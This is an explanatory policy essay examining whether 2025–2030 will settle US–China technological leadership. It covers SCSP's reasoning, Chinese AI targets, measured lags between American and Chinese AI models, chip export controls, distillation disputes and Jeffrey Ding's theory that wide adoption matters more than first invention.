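# Will the years 2025–2030 decide long-term US–China technological leadership?

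## The claim that 2025–2030 is decisive, and the reasons for those dates

The United States and China compete over advanced technologies such as computer chips, artificial intelligence (AI), mobile networks, medicines, batteries and satellites. Both governments treat success in these fields as a source of military and political power as well as income. In 2022 a Washington group called the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argued that the years 2025–2030 would settle the contest. American officials and AI companies have since made related claims, some with an earlier deadline. If these claims are right, a lead won or lost by about 2030 will shape relations between the two countries for decades, and almost any effort to win it in time would seem worthwhile. But a mistaken deadline could push governments to act hastily and take risks for little gain.

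"Technological leadership" can mean having the best technology, using it most widely at home, selling the most of it abroad, or having the most capacity to manufacture it. A country can lead in one of these ways and trail badly in another, so it matters which one a forecast is about.

SCSP is a privately funded non-profit chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which finished its work in October 2021. Several of the commission's leaders and staff moved to SCSP. They modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger directed. That project examined how the United States should respond to a Soviet rival that was approaching nuclear parity. Kissinger also wrote the letter that opens SCSP's first major report.

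### SCSP's four reasons

SCSP's report *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* came out in September 2022 after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. It opens with a scenario of American defeat in which China controls the design and production of solar, wind and nuclear technology, Chinese platforms replace American cloud services and search engines, Beijing annexes Taiwan, and the United States loses its supply of advanced chips. A short passage headed "Why 2025-2030" then gives four quite different reasons for the dates.

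SCSP first argued that key parts of Beijing's military and economic plans must succeed this decade, because demographic and economic decline will soon close China's window of opportunity "unless technology provides an escape ramp". It based this forecast on a comparison of the US and Chinese economies to 2035, which it had commissioned from a consultancy, Fathom Financial Consulting. SCSP added that the Chinese military was building the capability to invade Taiwan within the decade. It concluded that leaders who know their window is closing may accept more risk before 2030.

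Another reason was that companies and countries were about to determine who would supply the dominant platforms in AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and new forms of energy. Platforms are the infrastructure and products on which other people build their own. SCSP regarded all four fields as general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change many industries at once. It wrote in the report's technology chapter that such technologies drive growth "for decades once they gain wide adoption".

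The European Union, China and others were also writing regulations for AI and the digital economy, while the United States relied on state laws and voluntary frameworks. American firms might end up working under rules that foreign governments had written.

The last reason was the American political calendar. A presidential term would begin in January 2025, and Congress had only one full legislative cycle left before then, so anyone who wanted the United States in a better position by 2025 had to start in 2022.

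### Three claims that the word "decisive" runs together

A decisive window is a limited period in which action can settle a contest, after which the result is hard to change. Someone who says that 2025–2030 is such a window may be making any of these claims:

- Acting soon is valuable. The same money or law does more good in 2026 than in 2032.
- Acting later cannot make up for it. No affordable effort after 2030 would repair a failure before 2030.
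- The outcome will persist. Whoever leads in 2030 will still lead decades later.

The claim that late action will fail is easy to confuse with the claim that an early lead will last, but either can be true without the other. A manufacturer that missed the fifth generation of mobile networks (5G) cannot win that market in 2032 however much it spends. The 5G leader's advantage still does not last, because the industry expects 6G from about 2030, and the contest for network equipment will open again. A lead can also last simply because the leader keeps investing, even if rivals never faced a deadline for catching up.

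The calendar argument gives Washington a reason to act soon and have its bills ready in time, but it doesn't show that 2025–2030 is decisive. Much the same argument could be made about the presidential term that begins in January 2029. The argument about rules is a little stronger, because companies build products around the first regulations they face, but legislatures do amend their laws.

If China's prospects darken after 2030 whatever the United States does, as the argument about Chinese decline holds, then the American task is to hold out until then. Washington would need to deter an attack on Taiwan and prevent China from using technology to escape that decline, and afterward its position relative to China would improve. The argument supports vigilance over a few dangerous years, but it is a poor reason to think that an American setback before 2030 would be permanent, because SCSP itself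 forecasts that China will weaken.

The remaining reason, platforms, is the only one of the four that bears directly on whether a lead persists. SCSP's own history of the subject provides evidence both for and against it. It described how the United States had neglected microelectronics, 5G and AI, and how two administrations and Congress then "averted crises that were decades in the making". If late action averted those crises, the United States had not started too late.

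The record since then is less comforting. In SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena*, a January 2025 update, analysts still put China ahead in 5G with high confidence and expected the trend to continue. Batteries are a clearer test because the United States did make a large, late effort there. Investment in battery manufacturing was nearly $43 billion from 2023 to 2024, and the number of battery plants rose from two in 2019 to more than 34 in 2024. But in 2023 China's manufacturing capacity was 1,705 gigawatt-hours, compared with 93 in the United States. These figures somewhat overstate China's lead because some of the new plants had yet to reach full output, but a gap of eighteen to one will not close quickly. This is good evidence that manufacturing leads are hard to reverse. Those leads depend on mineral refining, factories and suppliers, so a lead in software may not be as durable.

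Elsewhere in the 2022 report, SCSP also looked beyond 2030, calling for institutions that could support strategy "across a multi-decade competition".

### China's timetable

If Beijing believed it had to win before 2030 or not at all, one might expect its plans to target that year, and some do. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces current policy to a 2017 plan to become a global AI leader by 2030, and SCSP relied on the same plan in 2022.

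The newer targets treat 2030 as an intermediate date. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which aims to put AI into every major sector of the economy and government. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the penetration rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, the final milestone, China is to have "fully entered" the stage of an intelligent economy and a smart society, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The targets measure how widely people and firms use AI and do not include overtaking America's best models.

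The five-year plan that China adopted in 2026 also ends in 2030. This is weaker evidence that 2030 is a decisive date than it seems, because China's plans run in five-year blocks that end in years ending in zero or five.

Chinese commentators describe a long campaign too. The technology outlet Synced (2025) described "AI+" as the start of a new ten-year period that would end with China "fully AI-ized". Liu Dian, a Fudan University researcher cited in Chinascope's *China Elevates “AI+” National Strategy with Ambitious 2035 Vision*, did see the policy as a bid for a dominant position in global AI, but its horizon is 2035. China's official position on the wider rivalry implies even more patience. As SCSP summarised it, the country's leaders hold that economic power is moving from West to East and that China's rise is on track. Leaders who believe this have little reason to gamble on a five-year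 window.

All this is public material, and a government that feared decline would be unlikely to publicize it. China's economic trouble is real. The share of its industrial firms operating at a loss reached 30 percent in 2025, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. But China has so far made rapid technical progress despite weak growth. SCSP had softened its own position by May 2024. In its *Vision for Competitiveness*, it wrote that the slowdown had delayed, "possibly in perpetuity", China's hope of becoming the largest economy. It also judged that these weaknesses were unlikely to bring down the Communist Party and did not make China's technological plans less worrying.

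Populations shrink over decades, and nothing in China's demography points to 2030 in particular. The argument gives a plausible reason to worry about Chinese risk-taking over Taiwan, but it is a weak reason to expect the technology contest to end on a particular date.

### Whose window is closing?

*The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (Brookings, June 2026), a commentary by an engineering professor, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the window is closing for the United States. China's spending on research and development has caught up with the American total, and China leads in industrial robots, batteries and clean energy. The author thinks it is a mistake to ask how many months ahead the United States is in AI, because countries only months apart are "for all practical purposes in a dead heat" and the rate of progress matters more. In 2017 nobody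 measured the American lead in months. If both countries kept their present pace until 2036, the United States would be the one trying to prove that it was a peer.

That last step is a crude extrapolation, because a country that is catching up can copy, hire and buy what others have worked out, but loses that advantage as it closes the gap. The commentary's proposed remedy, that Washington reopen the supply of foreign engineers, has firmer support, since about two in three technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. The evidence that this supply is shrinking is weaker, as the author describes fewer inquiries from overseas students but admits that this is anecdotal. According to the commentary, cutting off the supply would do damage over "years and decades", so the window would close gradually rather than in a particular year.

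The commentary also sets a lower bar than SCSP does. By that standard, the United States can benefit from AI without being the uncontested leader, as long as it avoids becoming "a clear laggard".

SCSP, arguing from demography, and Brookings, arguing from talent, disagree on which country time favours, but both recommend acting soon. The case for a deadline depends on settling which country is running out of time, although their shared recommendation suggests that the case for prompt action does not.

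The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), another body that advises Congress, warned in April 2025 that policymakers had three years, until April 2028, to act on biotechnology. It repeated the warning that December in *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), and in February 2026 its leaders wrote in *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) that the United States was already losing. Yet the commission also projects that Chinese drugs will make up 35 percent of American drug approvals in 2040. A 2028 deadline is compatible with a 2040 result, but the commission would need to show that policy after 2028 could not change the trend in the remaining twelve years.

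### Who is ahead, and in what sense

Published rankings disagree widely about whether the United States or China leads in technology. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025) reported that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks China first for high-quality research in 66 of 74 technologies. In the same year, Harvard's Belfer Center put the United States ahead in all five sectors it covers: AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum, according to OODA Loop's *It's Not Just AI*. The results depend heavily on what the analyst counts. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the consultancy Rhodium Group, argues that the usual accounts of AI competition overstate the US position because they leave out raw materials, energy, networks and everyday devices, where China is stronger.

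The United States leads in designing small nuclear reactors, for example, while China leads in the capacity to build and deploy them, according to SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026). But China also lags in some kinds of manufacturing. According to *Tech Edge* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Chinese firms have yet to make a jet engine that passes certification, and their most advanced machine tools are no match for those of foreign rivals.

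The table compares SCSP's 2022 judgements on nine technologies with the best later assessments. Most of the later ones also come from SCSP, including *The Quantum Competition* (2026). For AI, the table also uses Fortune (2026), which reported on Stanford University's annual AI survey, and a research centre at the bank JPMorganChase.

| Technology | SCSP in 2022 | Assessment in 2025–2026 | Assessor |
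|---|---|---|---|
| 5G networks | China ahead | China ahead, trend towards China | SCSP |
| Commercial drones | China ahead | China ahead, trend towards China | SCSP |
| Hypersonic weapons | China ahead | No later verdict in these assessments | – |
| Lithium batteries | China ahead | China ahead, trend contested | SCSP |
| AI | Small US lead | US ahead in the most capable models; overall lead "nearly erased" | JPMorganChase; Stanford, in Fortune |
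| Biotechnology | Modest US lead | US ahead but narrowing; could shift by 2030 | SCSP |
| Quantum | Modest US lead | Slight US lead | SCSP |
| Commercial space | Modest US lead | Low-orbit satellites contested, trend towards US | SCSP |
| Cloud computing | Modest US lead | US ahead in deploying advanced computing power (nearest measure) | JPMorganChase |

SCSP warned in 2022 that the modest American leads could flip. Four years later, none has clearly done so, and China has kept its own leads in 5G, drones and batteries. However, SCSP's labels are only a rough guide to who leads, and its method changed between 2025 and 2026. Its January 2025 update labeled low-orbit satellites "contested" but also described a "commanding" American lead in deploying them. About 6,764 Starlink satellites were in orbit at the time, while China had just launched its first batches of 18.

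The United States seems closest to losing its lead in biotechnology, though who is ahead depends on how leadership is defined. Semafor's *China rapidly catching up with US in biotech* describes a survey in which American industry and academic leaders rated the two countries equal in scientific discovery, the United States ahead in talent and in bringing research to market, and China ahead in manufacturing and clinical development. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment see a similar division in biomanufacturing, where Western producers hold the lucrative market for medical products, while Chinese firms specialise in bulk industrial products and are better placed for future uses outside health care.

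A ranking that barely moves in four years is some evidence that leads persist, but not that there will be a decisive moment. SCSP itself wrote in its June 2026 quantum assessment that there may be "no single moment of victory or defeat", only gradual shifts in the balance. It still expected "enduring" advantages for whichever country leads in deploying practical systems. This view, that leads can last without a decisive moment, fits the table better than the language of 2022 does.

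### How the claim has changed since 2022

The White House soon expressed the same idea, though it may already have held it. On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, congratulated SCSP on its report at the group's summit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named three families of technology that would matter most "over the coming decade": computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He also said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This was the reasoning behind the export controls on chips that followed in October.

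That same month, the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) placed the country in "the early years of a decisive decade". Its time frame was looser than SCSP's, and it explicitly claimed that the effects would last. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden warns US faces 'decisive decade' in rivalry with China* (2022) quotes its statement that current choices would set a course that "determines our competitive position long into the future".

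When Sullivan told reporters what would happen if the country lost time, his leading example was that it would be unable to keep pace with the climate crisis (Breaking Defense, 2022). Greenhouse gases accumulate, so a decade wasted on climate is hard to recover. He made a milder claim about China, that the decade was critical for "defining the terms of competition". The strategy applied one slogan to both problems, though the case for irreversibility is much stronger for climate. Replying in Chinese state media, Lamb (2022), a British-educated commentator, objected to the rivalry itself rather than to the dates, and called the strategy the product of a "Cold War mentality".

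SCSP has kept 2030 as the end of the critical window, but the start now moves with the calendar, so the window gets shorter each year. Its *Vision for Competitiveness* of May 2024 said, "Success between 2025 and 2030 is critical." *Offset-X Evolved*, an SCSP defence paper from September 2025, put the critical window "between now and 2030". In late October 2026, SCSP's website used the same words, alongside the Biden-era phrase "decisive decade".

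The reasons given for the dates have changed more than the dates themselves. The 2022 list put China's economic and demographic decline first and treated AI as one of several platform technologies. By 2024, after ChatGPT's release, SCSP was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people use to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at or above expert level. It expected other countries to try to build AGI first and warned that America's current lead in AI "by no means guarantees an enduring advantage". In January 2025 SCSP put the earliest arrival of AGI at 2025–2027, based on an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The possible arrival of AGI is a reason for the dates that was not on the 2022 list. If AGI arrives before 2030 and gives the country that builds it a self-reinforcing advantage, the period could be decisive, even though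 ageing populations and election calendars cannot make it so.

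## Would an AI lead won before 2030 last?

An AI lead could reinforce itself because AI systems can help build better AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the effect is strong enough, a country that starts this process a few months before its rival could build a large lead in that time.

### The argument for a lasting lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that even a lead of months could be decisive. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run millions of copies around the clock and make about ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting systems would speed up research in other fields, including weapons. Aschenbrenner compared the outcome to the 1991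 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours.

He raised the main objections himself. Automated researchers would still need compute (advanced chips and the processing power they supply) to run experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. He expected these obstacles to slow the process without stopping it. But even if research runs at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lead is worth only five years of ordinary progress. Matching the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War would take a lead of two or three years, or a much greater speed-up.

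The idea soon reached Congress. In November 2024 the USCC recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic started from similar premises but recommended a different policy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that US export controls on chips had failed. Amodei argued in an essay that the controls now mattered more. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the critical period would be 2026 or 2027, "or at the latest, 2030". He accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because AI was moving so quickly. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. In September 2026 he went further and called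 for a slowdown.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, explains the mechanism in more detail. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. This cycle speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The company thinks Washington could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. In the paper's favourable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

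Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back cheaper competitors. It also claims less than "lock in" suggests. The company expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a lead gives democracies time to set rules.

### What lock-in requires

For a lead to grow, the leader has to keep improving faster than the follower. Copying has to stay slow, or the follower will benefit from the leader's research without paying for it. The leader also has to turn its advantage into something that lasts, such as military strength or control of a market, before the advantage erodes.

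If AI capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has models 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. With a six-month lead, its models are 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every 12 months, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every 3. So if AI research speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. The open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. In practice, both could handle tasks of under eight hours, but only the closed models could manage tasks of 8 to 12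 hours. In cybersecurity, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported a doubling time of 5.7 months and a lag of the same length, which put the leading models ahead by a factor of two.

At Mozilla's doubling rate for closed models, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would amount to a 4.5- to 21-fold advantage, a very different sort of lead from today's.

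However, the formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, so the follower stays *L* months behind. Lock-in requires the leader to improve faster, but Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates probably won't hold, because catching up gets harder near the frontier.

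### How far behind Chinese models have been

In 2023 the best open models were well behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. DeepSeek's R1 followed a month later, and Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it reached its score 130 days after the first closed model did.

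Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, has the longest data series comparing the two countries. It found in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. For open-weight models, which are not all Chinese, Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

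The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a larger gap, putting DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. The model looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance and used a method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, with 97 percent against 100 on one test, but scored 44 percent against 78 on a private software test that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

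*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figures are probably the better guide to how well models handle unfamiliar work, because public questions can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

Cybersecurity results fall between the two. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached its estimate by comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

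| Measured | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2026 | Chinese and US models, general index | 7 months on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and closed models | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, partly private tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
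| May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 93 days | Raschka |

The measured gap also depends on the date, because labs release models in bursts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared. Willison (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on another index at its October launch, above three American flagship models and three points below the leader. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached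 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The estimated lag also depends on how it is defined. Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models rarely have identical scores, so using the next model up understates the lag and using the next model down overstates it. This effect appears large in Epoch AI's figures. Its May estimate of four months corresponded to a gap of eight index points, but Epoch AI also found that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months.

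These measurements leave out models that labs have not released publicly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A lab that privately used its best model to speed up its own research could widen its lead for months while the published gap stayed the same. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic reports that they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary.

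On the public evidence, the United States has led by roughly three to eight months for most of the period since R1, with no clear trend towards the gap narrowing or widening. A country can keep its lead even if no single company stays in front for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

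Expert opinion on who leads in AI has shifted far more than the measurements have. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, who later founded SCSP, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's software chief, said China had already won. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were two or three years behind. Schmidt said in May 2024 that America was two or three years ahead, but in December he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months. When R1 appeared, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". The USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) described a narrow American lead and a gap that had "narrowed dramatically in 2025". Close observers have announced a decisive change every couple of years, which is a good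 reason to be wary of the next announcement.

### Will chips keep the gap open?

There is strong evidence that China makes far less compute than the United States. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. On these figures, Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Feith cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2 percent of American production.

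Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner, TSMC, because export controls deny China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and linking thousands of them together, but Nvidia is also improving. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Buildings and electricity are less of a problem for China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres there, against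 56 in the United States.

But Chinese labs also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign cloud computing that China rents at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even the 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for that year, which would be equivalent to at most about 750,000 H100s on Somala and Bye's figures. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

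Smuggling adds to China's chip supply. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei said in 2025 that controls could never stop China from buying tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million. Chinese companies have now gained access on that scale by renting chips. Amodei was less worried about rented chips because Washington can cut off access at once, although a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained.

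America is only months ahead despite having much more compute, partly because no single lab has all of it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. China could narrow the gap between its leading project and America's by concentrating its chips in one project, but the United States could do the same with far more chips. American companies are also spending more. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

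An AI lead that rests on export controls can shrink with a single decision in Washington, and American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly since early 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In May it dropped a separate Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. It reversed the H20 decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent, and new rules in January 2026 let officials approve them case by case.

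Nvidia and other critics argue that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by handing customers to Huawei. Some evidence supports this. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 when it came back on sale, and *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls, and quotes a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that imports would slow domestic efforts.

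The critics' argument looks weak for the years before 2030, because Huawei has plenty of demand and is short of manufacturing capacity. It is more plausible over a longer period, because a guaranteed home market funds years of learning, and JPMorganChase expects China to develop comparable technology eventually. The chip advantage could well last until 2030 and be gone by 2040, so the AI lead would need some other support by then.

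### Copying and the dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, but American companies restrict its use by competitors, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Anthropic argues that distillation lets these labs reproduce years of research at a fraction of the cost. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American ones as further evidence of distillation, because the lag matches the time needed to distil an American model and release a Chinese one.

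A steady lag has explanations other than copying, though. Chinese labs also read published research, and they learn what is possible from each American release. Their release schedules would produce a lag of a few months even without copying.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. The company says Kimi K3 improved mainly through original work on the model's architecture, including new ways of handling attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng (佘, 2026). 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and presents the model as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying.

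It is a fair counterexample to that extreme claim. But a lab can design its own architecture and still train it on another company's outputs, and Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defences improved. One release is not enough to show how much distillation contributes. If it contributes a lot and the new defences hold, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027.

### Using a lead before it erodes

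Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a short lead with lasting effects. Anthropic reports that, with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed even after China has an equally good model.

An advantage in cyberattack is harder to keep. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps, while China's Kimi K3 averaged only 17. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. The simulation had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected targets.

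Anthropic expects armed forces to deploy new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years". If so, even a six-month lead could matter in a crisis, unless a rival sabotaged the leader first. Existing forces would limit what the leader could do in that time, since a better model does not by itself remove China's nuclear weapons. Markets and armies also take time to adopt new tools, and Jeffrey Ding argues in reply to Anthropic that wide adoption matters more than having the best model first.

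## Does leadership come from inventing first or from wide use?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases his view on his study of how economic power moved between countries in three industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he found that the differences that mattered took decades to appear. If AI follows the same pattern, five years is too short to decide which country will lead in the long term.

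### Two theories of how technology shifts power

Ding wrote the book to challenge an older theory, which holds that a few new industries, such as cotton textiles or semiconductors, drive growth in each era. The country that innovates first in these "leading sectors" earns large profits while it has few competitors, reinvests the money and sells to the rest of the world. Its advantage comes early and in a small number of industries. A government that accepts this theory will want to dominate AI quickly, before rivals enter the market.

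Ding thinks general-purpose technologies work differently. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review for the IMF, summarises his argument as being that long-run growth comes from adoption across many sectors, not dominance in a few. Firms need new equipment, skills and ways of working before they benefit from such a technology. By then the invention has usually reached several countries, and the one that uses it most widely pulls ahead. Ding puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the colleges, training schemes and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers, and less on star scientists.

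He tests the two theories on three cases:

- **Britain, about 1780 to 1840.** France had scientists at least as eminent as Britain's and trained a technical elite. Britain had many more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery, and they carried it from one industry to the next. Ding credits this broad mechanisation for Britain's rise, more than the spectacular growth of cotton.
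- **The United States, about 1870 to 1914.** Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the outstanding new science-based industry of the time, yet it was the United States that overtook Britain in productivity. American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
- **Japan, about 1960 to 2000.** Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. It never did. Ding's explanation is that American businesses took up computers more widely and American universities expanded computer science faster.

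Three cases are a small sample, and each has rival explanations. The United States had a vast home market and abundant raw materials, while Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990. Still, Germany and Japan are hard to explain with the older theory, because both won leading sectors and neither became the dominant economy.

Ding's theory is about economic growth, though, and dominating a leading sector can also give a country leverage over its rivals. The United States and its allies can restrict China's chip production because they dominate a few steps in making chips. Wide use of computers in their own economies would not have given them that ability.

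### A head start against faster adoption

A country that starts late can still win if it adopts a technology faster. Suppose country A starts in year 0 and needs 15 years to reach full use, while country B starts a year later but needs only 10. If both adopt at a steady pace, A has completed *t*/15 of the process after *t* years and B has completed (*t* − 1)/10. B catches up in year 3, when both are at 20 percent, and then moves ahead.

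After that B is ahead, but not by much at first. In year 5 B has reached 40 percent and A 33 percent. The gap is widest in year 11, when B reaches 100 percent and A is at 73 percent. If year 0 were 2025, the two countries would still be close in 2030, and the gap would be widest in 2036.

Real adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so the exact years mean little. But the example shows why a lead of a few months in the best models could matter less than a modest difference in the speed of adoption.

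### Why use lags behind invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and adopting them. A new method can spread between laboratories in months. Applications take longer because a product has to work reliably in conditions its makers did not test. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but an independent study of hospital patients found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

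Adoption is slower still because organisations have to change how they work. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did not noticeably raise factory productivity for about 40 years. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

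Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that a "normal" technology can still transform society, as electricity did.

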